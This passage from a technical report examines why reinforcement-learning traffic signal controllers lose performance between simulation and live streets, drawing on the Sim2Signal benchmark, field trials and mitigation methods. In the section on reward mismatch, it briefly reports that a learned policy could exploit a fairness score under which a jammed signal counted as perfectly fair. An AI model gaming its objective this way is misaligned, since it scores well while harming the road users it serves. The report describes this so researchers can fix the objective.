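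Other simulations show a similar pattern. El-Tantawy and Abdulhai reported that MARLIN reduced delay at five simulated intersections in downtown Toronto by 32–63% compared with fixed timings, and by 7–12% compared with RL controllers that did not coordinate. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) modelled a road with several signals in Coral Gables, Florida, and its learned policies reduced delay by 4.9–19.9% compared with actuated control, depending on the time of day. The results are not directly comparable because the roads and traffic differ, but a reported reduction of 40% or more usually means that the baseline was a fixed plan.

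In live trials, the old signal plan may also be out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) reports that engineers often review preset plans only every two to five years. The University of Michigan system used in the pilot, which is not described as reinforcement learning, updates the timings every few weeks using GPS data from as little as 5% of vehicles. It reduced stops by 20–30% in Birmingham. At four intersections in Farmington Hills, delay fell by 30% and stops by 40%.

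These gains are as large as those reported for the learned controller in Salford, and they required no second-by-second control. The estimated cost is about $2,500 per intersection per year, while installing roadside detectors and real-time control can cost up to $50,000 per intersection. Because the gains are similar, a trial that compares a learned policy with an old plan cannot show whether the learning was necessary. A better trial would also test a conventional plan based on current traffic and give all controllers access to the same sensors.

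### The live record

None of the systems below has both simulated and live results for the same site, measure and baseline, so their results don't quantify the gap between simulation and live operation, as those of the Ghent battery trial do. Researchers have studied that gap mainly by training a policy in one simulator and testing it in another. The table includes systems that do not use RL, or whose method is unclear, only for comparison.

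| System | Method | Site | Duration | Comparator | Simulated result | Live result | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLIN | RL | Burlington, Ontario | Not reported | Existing signals | 8–25% shorter travel times | Not reported | Developers |
| VivaCity | RL | One junction in Salford, England | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 23% shorter journey times | VivaCity |
| VivaCity | RL | Cambridge, England | Not reported | Recalibrated MOVA8 | Not reported | Similar journey times for motor traffic | External, according to VivaCity |
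| Traffic-R1 | Language model trained with RL; experts approve routine plans | Ten intersections in an unnamed Chinese city | Six weeks, alternating weekly | Manual control | On other networks, travel times 21–44% shorter than fixed-time and 1.5–7.3% shorter than max-pressure | Average queue 9.3% shorter, maximum queue 4.4% shorter | Developers |
| eMARLIN-T | RL | Four intersections in Toronto | Not reported | Fine-tuned actuated control | 30% less delay | Not reported | Not reported |
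| San Anselmo controller | Real-time simulation; RL not reported | One intersection in California | Not reported; in use from August 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | About 30% less time in traffic | Not reported |
| Chattanooga controller | Model predictive control, not RL | Four intersections in Tennessee | Two hours a day for four days | Existing midday plan, weeks before and after | Not reported | 8–32% less delay from 12:00 in hourly data; 45% less overall in individual vehicle data | Developers |
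| University of Michigan system | Retiming from GPS data, not described as RL | 34 intersections in Birmingham, Michigan | 18 months | Not reported | Not reported | 20–30% fewer stops | Not reported |
| Surtrac | Adaptive control, not described as RL | One road in Peterborough, Ontario | Not reported | Time-of-day plans, alternating | Not reported | About 11% shorter travel times eastbound | Not reported |

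## Why does performance fall between simulation and live operation, and what reduces the fall?

Training fits a policy to its simulator, including the simulator's errors, so the policy can perform worse where reality differs. Al Rafi and colleagues tested four kinds of difference separately in Sim2Signal, their traffic signal benchmark: delayed actions, faulty observations, changed traffic behaviour and changed goals. Policies transferred without adaptation (direct transfer) lost performance under all four. Delayed actions reduced performance the most but were among the easiest to correct. No method worked in every case against the other three.

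### Four kinds of mismatch

In practice, the controller receives only an observation $o_t$ of the true state $s_t$, and the equipment may carry out an action $\tilde{a}_t$ that differs from the requested action $a_t$:

$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = g(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, \tilde{a}_t, s_{t+1})$$

A simulator has its own version of each of these functions, and any of them can differ from the real one.

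| Mismatch | What differs | Battery example | Intersection example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation ($h$) | What the controller measures | A fault delays the indicative price | A camera misses a car |
| Action ($g$) | How the equipment carries out a request | The battery takes seconds to change its power | The signal shows a countdown before it changes |
| Transition ($T$) | How the system responds | Heat makes the battery less efficient | Cars pull away more slowly in snow |
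| Reward ($R$) | What counts as good performance | Training ignores battery wear, but the owner pays for it | Training counts queues, but the city also cares about emissions |

In *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Müller and Sabatelli show a camera image from a rainy night at the Lemgo intersection, where the detection system missed a vehicle.

The Ghent home battery trial had observation, action and transition mismatches in the same week, so it could not show how much each one affected performance. A benchmark can measure each effect separately by introducing the mismatches one at a time.

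### How Sim2Signal isolates each mismatch

Sim2Signal contains no live traffic. Policies train in CityFlow, and SUMO stands in for reality. The ten road networks come from five places: Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place supplies one network with a single intersection and one with several, up to 16. The two base controllers are a DQN and PressLight, a learned controller that builds on max-pressure control. Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 mitigation methods across 33 settings, which took 3,760 runs. The procedure was as follows:

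1. Train a policy in CityFlow.
2. Calibrate the simulated vehicles so that this policy produces similar travel times in SUMO.
3. Introduce one mismatch in SUMO, such as dead detectors.
4. Run the unchanged policy there and record the extra travel time, $\Delta = m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{sim}}$.
5. Give each mitigation method up to 300 further simulated hours, at most 100 of them in SUMO, and measure again.

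The calibration in step 2 left differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds between the simulators, which matter on short trips. At the single Cologne intersection, the DQN's average travel time was 42.1 seconds in CityFlow and 55.4 in SUMO, even without an added mismatch. With mild detector noise, the recorded loss was 13.7 seconds, including the original 13.3-second difference. Losses of less than about 20 seconds may therefore reflect the choice of simulators more than the mismatch.

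The main limitation is that a second simulator measures sensitivity to the changes researchers chose, not live performance. The loss depends largely on how severe they make the snow or how many detectors they make fail. Apart from some combined detector faults, each run also contains only one mismatch, while a real intersection can have all four at once. The benchmark leaves out pedestrians, so it cannot show whether a method speeds up cars at pedestrians' expense. None of the live signal trials described earlier has the paired results needed to check the benchmark against a real street.

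The scoring also favours the mitigation methods. For observation, action and transition mismatches, their score is the average of the five best evaluations in SUMO, while direct transfer's score comes from a single evaluation. A city could not try dozens of versions of a policy in real traffic and count only the best five. All runs also used the same random seed, so the result for any one network and setting could be partly due to luck.

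### How much travel time did the policies lose?

The table shows examples for the DQN, chosen to show the range of results. The last three columns give the extra travel time compared with the training simulator.

| Change in SUMO | Network | Travel time in training (s) | Direct transfer (s) | Best method (s) | Worst method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy detectors | Tempe, 1 signal | 143 | +36 | +15 | +40 |
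| Detectors cover only 10 m | Bullhead City, 1 signal | 118 | +2,373 | +12 | +197 |
| Detectors cover only 20 m | Hangzhou, 1 signal | 114 | +135 | +124 | +296 |
| Each detector has a 50% chance of failing | Cologne, 1 signal | 42 | +60 | +171 | +398 |
| Snow | Tempe, 1 signal | 143 | +1,036 | +71 | +104 |
| Rain | Bullhead City, 1 signal | 118 | +2,029 | +14 | +19 |
| Heavily loaded vehicles | Cologne, 3 signals | 67 | +183 | +61 | +340 |
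| Snow | Hangzhou, 16 signals | 355 | +87 | +46 | +113 |

The losses of over 2,000 seconds reflect near-total failures. With detectors that covered only the last 10 metres before the stop line, the Bullhead City policy let 55 vehicles through in an hour, while the best mitigation method let 1,372 through. Such short coverage is realistic because wire loops cover between a few metres and about 35 metres of road.

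More severe changes did not always cause larger losses. On the network with three signals in Bullhead City, direct transfer lost 1,951 seconds when detectors covered 50 metres, 260 seconds at 20 metres and 1,521 seconds at 10 metres. The policy had trained on complete readings, so all three cases differed from its training conditions. Passing a test at one level of detector coverage would therefore be weak evidence that a policy performs well at another.

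Performance tended to fall the most and recover the most in congested networks. At the quiet single intersection in Ingolstadt, direct transfer usually lost little, and the best methods did not improve on it. After mitigation, the results for DQN and PressLight were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases, so the remaining loss seems to depend mostly on the network and the mismatch.

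A method can recover much of the lost performance and still leave a policy worse than a simple baseline. On the Tempe network with 16 signals, 10-metre detector coverage raised the average travel time to 866 seconds. The best method reduced it to 403 seconds, removing 59% of the increase, but the average was only 133 seconds under a fixed-time plan, which doesn't use detectors. A city that requires a new policy to do no worse than its existing signals should reject the learned policy in this case.

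Conventional controllers that rely on detectors can fail too, so avoiding machine learning does not remove the risk. On the Cologne network with three signals, where each detector had a 5% chance of failing, max-pressure control averaged 1,257 seconds, while the learned policy averaged 144 seconds without any mitigation. This is a single run, so an unlucky choice of failed detectors may explain the size of the difference.

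### Delayed actions: predict the state in which they will land

Many signals display a countdown, and a requested change takes effect only when the countdown ends. In Sim2Signal, the controller made a decision every 10 seconds, but its requests took effect 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds later. These delayed settings had the highest median loss of any group.

With a 20-second delay, two earlier requests have yet to take effect whenever the controller makes a new one. Suppose the policy gives green to the longer queue. The north–south road has a green light and twelve cars waiting, and the east–west road has eight cars waiting. Over the next 20 seconds, two more cars will arrive on the north–south road and five on the east–west road. One car leaves a moving queue every two seconds.

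1. Both pending requests keep north–south green, so ten cars will leave that road before the new request takes effect.
2. By then, north–south will have 12 + 2 − 10 = 4 cars waiting and east–west will have 8 + 5 = 13.
3. A policy that uses the current queues requests north–south, because twelve is more than eight.
4. A policy that predicts the later queues requests east–west, because thirteen is more than four.

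Training under the same delay does not solve this if the policy still receives only the current queues. Suppose instead that both pending requests are for east–west. Six seconds of yellow and all-red leave 14 seconds of green, so seven east–west cars get through. When the new request takes effect, 14 cars will be waiting north–south and six east–west, so the policy should request north–south.

The current queues and lights are the same in both cases, but the right request is different. A policy that observes only the queues and lights has to treat both cases alike. With more training, it can only learn which request works better on average.

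The missing information is the list of pending requests. For a delay of $d$ decisions, the controller needs to know $(s_t, a_{t-d}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$. A policy could learn a separate response to every such list, but with eight phases there are 64 possible lists for two pending requests and 262,144 for six. Prediction combines all this information into one expected state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+d} = F(s_t, a_{t-d}, \ldots, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s}_{t+d}, a)$$

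Here $F$ is a learned model of the traffic. With this prediction, the policy can choose almost as if there were no delay, because the Q-values refer to the state in which the action will take effect. The prediction is never exact, because nobody knows how many cars will arrive.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. Delayed-Q applies its model once for each pending request, while PRLight predicts the traffic at the end of the countdown in a single step. Both reduced the loss sharply. Two other methods recovered far less. One received the same amount of extra training without any delay, and the other trained under the delay but acted on the current observation. Therefore, neither extra training nor experience of the delay explains most of the improvement.

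The prediction methods assumed a delay of 20 seconds but still recovered much of the loss when the true delay was 60 seconds, perhaps because a forecast of the near future is a better guide than the present. A city could benefit without knowing the exact delay, though it could usually measure it.

Forbidden switches, the other action mismatch, caused some of the smallest losses, and mitigation reduced those losses well. Training with randomly chosen switching rules helped, and adding a shield that replaced each forbidden request with the best permitted one helped further.

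### Why a ten-second delay hardly matters to a battery

The length of a delay in seconds matters less than its length compared with the decision interval:

$$\frac{\text{delay}}{\text{decision interval}} = \frac{10}{120} \approx 0.08 \text{ in Ghent}, \qquad \frac{20}{10} = 2 \text{ to } \frac{60}{10} = 6 \text{ in Sim2Signal}$$

The shortest delay in the benchmark was twice as long as the battery's in seconds, but 24 times as long in decision intervals. In Ghent, each action took effect well before the next decision, so no earlier requests were pending and predicting the battery's state would have added almost nothing.

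The ratio depends on how often the controller decides. If the Ghent controller had made a decision every five seconds, the same ten-second delay would have spanned two decisions, as in the benchmark's mildest setting. Even then, the home battery would have been easier to predict than the traffic, because ten seconds at full power changes its stored energy by about 0.14% of capacity, while ten seconds of green lets five cars leave each lane.

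Late prices are a larger problem for battery traders, because Elia's indicative price lags by two minutes, which is a full decision interval in Ghent. The lag delays the observation rather than the action, so a model of the battery cannot correct it and the trader needs a price forecast.

### Estimating the true reading behind a faulty one

Reconstruction was the most successful method against observation mismatch. Researchers train a neural network to estimate the true readings from corrupted ones, and the policy uses those estimates. Reconstruction had a lower median loss than methods that train the policy on a compressed representation designed to ignore the corruption. This may be because a representation that ignores noise can also discard real differences between queues.

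Reconstruction was also unreliable. It reduced the loss from 2,373 to 12 seconds at the single Bullhead City intersection when detectors covered only 10 metres, but raised it from 135 to 264 seconds at the single Hangzhou intersection with 20-metre coverage.

Dead detectors caused the smallest median loss of the single detector faults, but mitigation often increased the loss. When each detector in Cologne had a 50% chance of failing, direct transfer lost 60 seconds and every mitigation method lost at least 171. That failure rate was outside the 10% to 30% range used to train the methods. But this does not fully explain their larger losses, because at the single Tempe intersection, with a 20% failure rate, direct transfer lost 11 seconds and the best method lost 18.

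Dead detectors are a realistic test condition. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors in which a quarter supplied no data. In practice, it is hard to decide when to switch a correction on, because the same method can improve performance at one intersection and worsen it at another.

### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, so that reality is more likely to resemble one of them. If $\mu$ is one set of simulator parameters and $M$ is the range from which training draws them, the goal is

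$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim M}\left[J_{\mu}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mu}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return with those parameters. The method needs no data from the real intersection. The cost is that the policy has to compromise between many kinds of traffic, some of which it may never encounter.

In 2023, Müller and Sabatelli tested domain randomisation at the simulated Lemgo intersection. At the start of each simulated hour, they drew new values for how closely drivers follow one another, how fast they accelerate, how heavy the traffic is and how often detectors miss a vehicle. Traffic volume varied between 85% and 118% of the measured level. They trained the policy for 10,000 simulated hours in SUMO, then tested it in VISSIM, a commercial simulator with a different model of driver behaviour and a more accurate layout of the intersection.

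They also tested meta-learning, which searches for a policy that can adapt quickly. For each version $i$ of the simulator, training first makes a small adjustment to the policy's parameters $\theta$, and then improves the starting point from which all these adjustments begin:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

Here $L_i$ is the training loss in version $i$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. After training, the researchers fine-tuned the policy with five simulated hours in VISSIM. The table gives averages over three levels of detector noise. The vehicle figure is the longest current wait in each lane, averaged over all lanes.

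| Training in SUMO | Queue length (m) | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 13.7 | 206.2 | 3.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 | 136.6 | 3.4 |
| Meta-learning before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 98.3 | 4.9 |
| Meta-learning after fine-tuning | 9.5 | 101.0 | 4.7 |

Domain randomisation cut vehicle waits by 34% without making pedestrians wait longer. Meta-learning cut vehicle waits by 52% but raised pedestrian waits by about 40%. A city might accept that increase because it averages only 1.4 seconds, but a benchmark without pedestrians could not have measured it.

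Fine-tuning improved the overall reward at two noise levels but reduced it at the third, leaving the average slightly worse. The benefit of meta-learning therefore came from training in SUMO, not from adapting to the new environment. Müller and Sabatelli suggest that adaptation suffered because the faulty detectors also supplied the data for the reward. If a detector misses a queue, the policy is rewarded as if it had cleared it. Meta-learning was also harder to use, because it learned nothing until the researchers shortened training episodes from an hour to 30 minutes.

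Training in VISSIM was too slow to produce a reference policy, so the results show which methods did better there but not how much of the performance loss they removed. The test also had no conventional controller. Müller and Sabatelli think a policy that transfers to VISSIM is highly likely to perform similarly on a real street because VISSIM is so realistic. But testing in a second simulator cannot reveal problems that both simulators leave out.

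In Sim2Signal, domain randomisation nearly halved the loss from snow on the large Hangzhou network, but at the single Ingolstadt intersection with 100-metre detector coverage, it raised the loss from 6 seconds to 124. The original policy worked well there, so training for many other conditions could worsen its performance much more than improve it.

### Matching the simulator to reality

Grounded action transformation uses data from the real environment to correct the simulator. It leaves the simulator's physics alone and changes the actions so that their simulated results match the real ones. Training then works as follows:

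1. The policy requests an action in the simulator.
2. A learned model predicts what that action would have done in reality.
3. A second model finds the simulated action that comes closest to this result.
4. The simulator carries out that action instead, and the policy learns from the outcome.

Grounding suits a battery well. In one of the Ghent tests, the home battery often charged at less than the 1 kW the policy set. If the actual rate were 0.8 kW, grounding would replace each request for 1 kW with 0.8 kW, and the simulated battery would fill as fast as the real one. A traffic signal has fewer options. If cars pull away slowly in snow, choosing a different phase does not make the simulated cars slower.

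Sim2Signal's snow setting reduces acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared, so a car takes 27 seconds instead of 5 to reach the speed limit. Overall, the original grounding method recovered almost none of the performance lost to this and the other transition mismatches. It nearly doubled the loss on the Cologne network with heavily loaded vehicles. A later version that accounts for uncertainty in its predictions did about as well as domain randomisation.

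Another approach is to estimate the simulator's parameters directly. Al Rafi and colleagues estimated five parameters from observed traffic, including acceleration and the gap between cars, and trained the policy with these estimates. At the single Tempe intersection, this cut the loss caused by snow from 1,036 seconds to 71, the best result of any method. Travel time was then 214 seconds, hardly better than the 221 seconds under a fixed-time plan in the same snow.

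The best methods in the benchmark usually estimated what had changed, such as the state after a delay or the true number of cars behind a noisy reading. But domain randomisation recovered about as much performance as parameter estimation when driving behaviour changed, and combined with a shield it was the best method when some switches were forbidden.

### When traffic demand changes

Sim2Signal keeps traffic demand the same in both simulators, so it does not test what happens when drivers start going to different places. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) studied this at an invented intersection in SUMO in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They trained one policy on a single demand pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C, then tested both on patterns that neither was trained on.

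Kwesiga and colleagues compared the learned policies with a demanding baseline, an actuated controller. They optimised its timings separately for each test pattern, using information about the new traffic that the learned policies lacked. On pattern A, both policies reduced average delay by 11–32% compared with actuated control, depending on the traffic movement.

On pattern D, which differed most from A, the policy trained on one pattern caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound left-turn and through traffic. The policy trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements but was slightly worse for northbound and southbound left turns, each of which had only 60 vehicles an hour. The reward added up the delay of all vehicles, so movements with few vehicles had little influence on it.

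Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that training on several patterns makes a policy robust even to highly dissimilar demand, but their dissimilarity scores suggest a narrower conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, pattern D is 0.60 away from A but only 0.35 away from B. The second policy had therefore trained on a pattern much closer to D, so the experiment tested it on less unfamiliar traffic than the first. An agency should still train on quiet nights, school holidays and match days, not just on one rush hour. With the more varied training, performance levelled off after about 1,250 simulated hours instead of 500.

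### When the city wants something else

To test reward mismatch, Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies on the usual traffic measures and then scored them on four other objectives, which emphasised efficiency, emissions, fairness or safety. The methods received only a total score for each simulated hour, not the formula used to calculate it. They used a policy trained directly on the true objective as the reference.

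Direct transfer fell short of this reference throughout, and only reward inference improved on direct transfer overall. Reward inference runs several short trial policies, uses their scores to estimate the weight of each goal, and retrains the policy with those weights. It also keeps the original policy as an option and chooses whichever policy scores best, so by design it could not do worse than direct transfer. Two other methods searched over many possible weights without this fallback and tended to make the results worse.

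Al Rafi and colleagues initially used a fairness objective that penalised differences in the number of vehicles served on each approach with a queue. Under this objective, a working signal that serves 600 vehicles from one road and 560 from another has a difference of 40, while a jammed signal that serves five from each has a difference of zero and counts as perfectly fair. They found that a policy could exploit this and added a penalty for waiting time.

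The safety objective covers only part of the risk. SUMO normally turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, so the researchers counted near misses in which a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. They did not count near misses between crossing or merging vehicles, so a policy could score well on safety while making left turns dangerous.

### Connecting real equipment to a simulator

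Hardware-in-the-loop tests, like the one with MARLIN, connect real equipment to a simulator. Simulated detectors send signals to a real controller, and the simulated cars respond to its phases. This can reveal delays, rejected requests and communication faults before the system is installed on a street. But it mainly tests for action mismatch. The detectors and drivers are still simulated, so the effects of snow or a blinded camera remain as uncertain as before.

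The Minnesota project *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* connected max-pressure control to a commercial signal controller in this way. The researchers simulated a real intersection in Hennepin County, using its layout and traffic data (Minnesota Transportation Research, *Refining max pressure traffic signal control to improve traffic flow*, 2025). The project's report concludes that max-pressure control can run safely on North American signal equipment. This supports using the same equipment for learned policies, but max-pressure is a fixed rule, so the test doesn't show how a learned policy would behave.

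Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* that advanced controllers need to choose phases as traffic changes, but existing testbeds support only preprogrammed timing plans. Their claim about existing testbeds seems too broad, since the Minnesota testbed ran an algorithm that responds to current queues, and the MARLIN test used a learned controller. Testbeds do need to support real-time phase choice, however, because a policy that works with a preset plan in the cabinet may still fail if the controller cannot accept a new request every few seconds.

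Energy researchers use similar tests. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) distinguishes controller tests, in which a device exchanges low-voltage signals with a simulated grid, from power tests, in which real equipment such as a battery exchanges electrical power with the simulation. A controller test could check whether a trading policy handles late prices correctly, but only a test with the actual battery could have revealed the undocumented behaviour at low charge that undermined the shield in Brussels.

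Researchers at Arizona State University have taken the vehicles out of the simulator too, running miniature robot cars through a small physical road network on the Duckietown platform. Duckietown (2025) reports that three signal policies gave repeatable results for traffic throughput, waiting time and the cars' battery use. Such a testbed includes real motion and imperfect equipment at low cost, but the robot cars do not reproduce drivers who speed up at a yellow light or pedestrians who cross on red.
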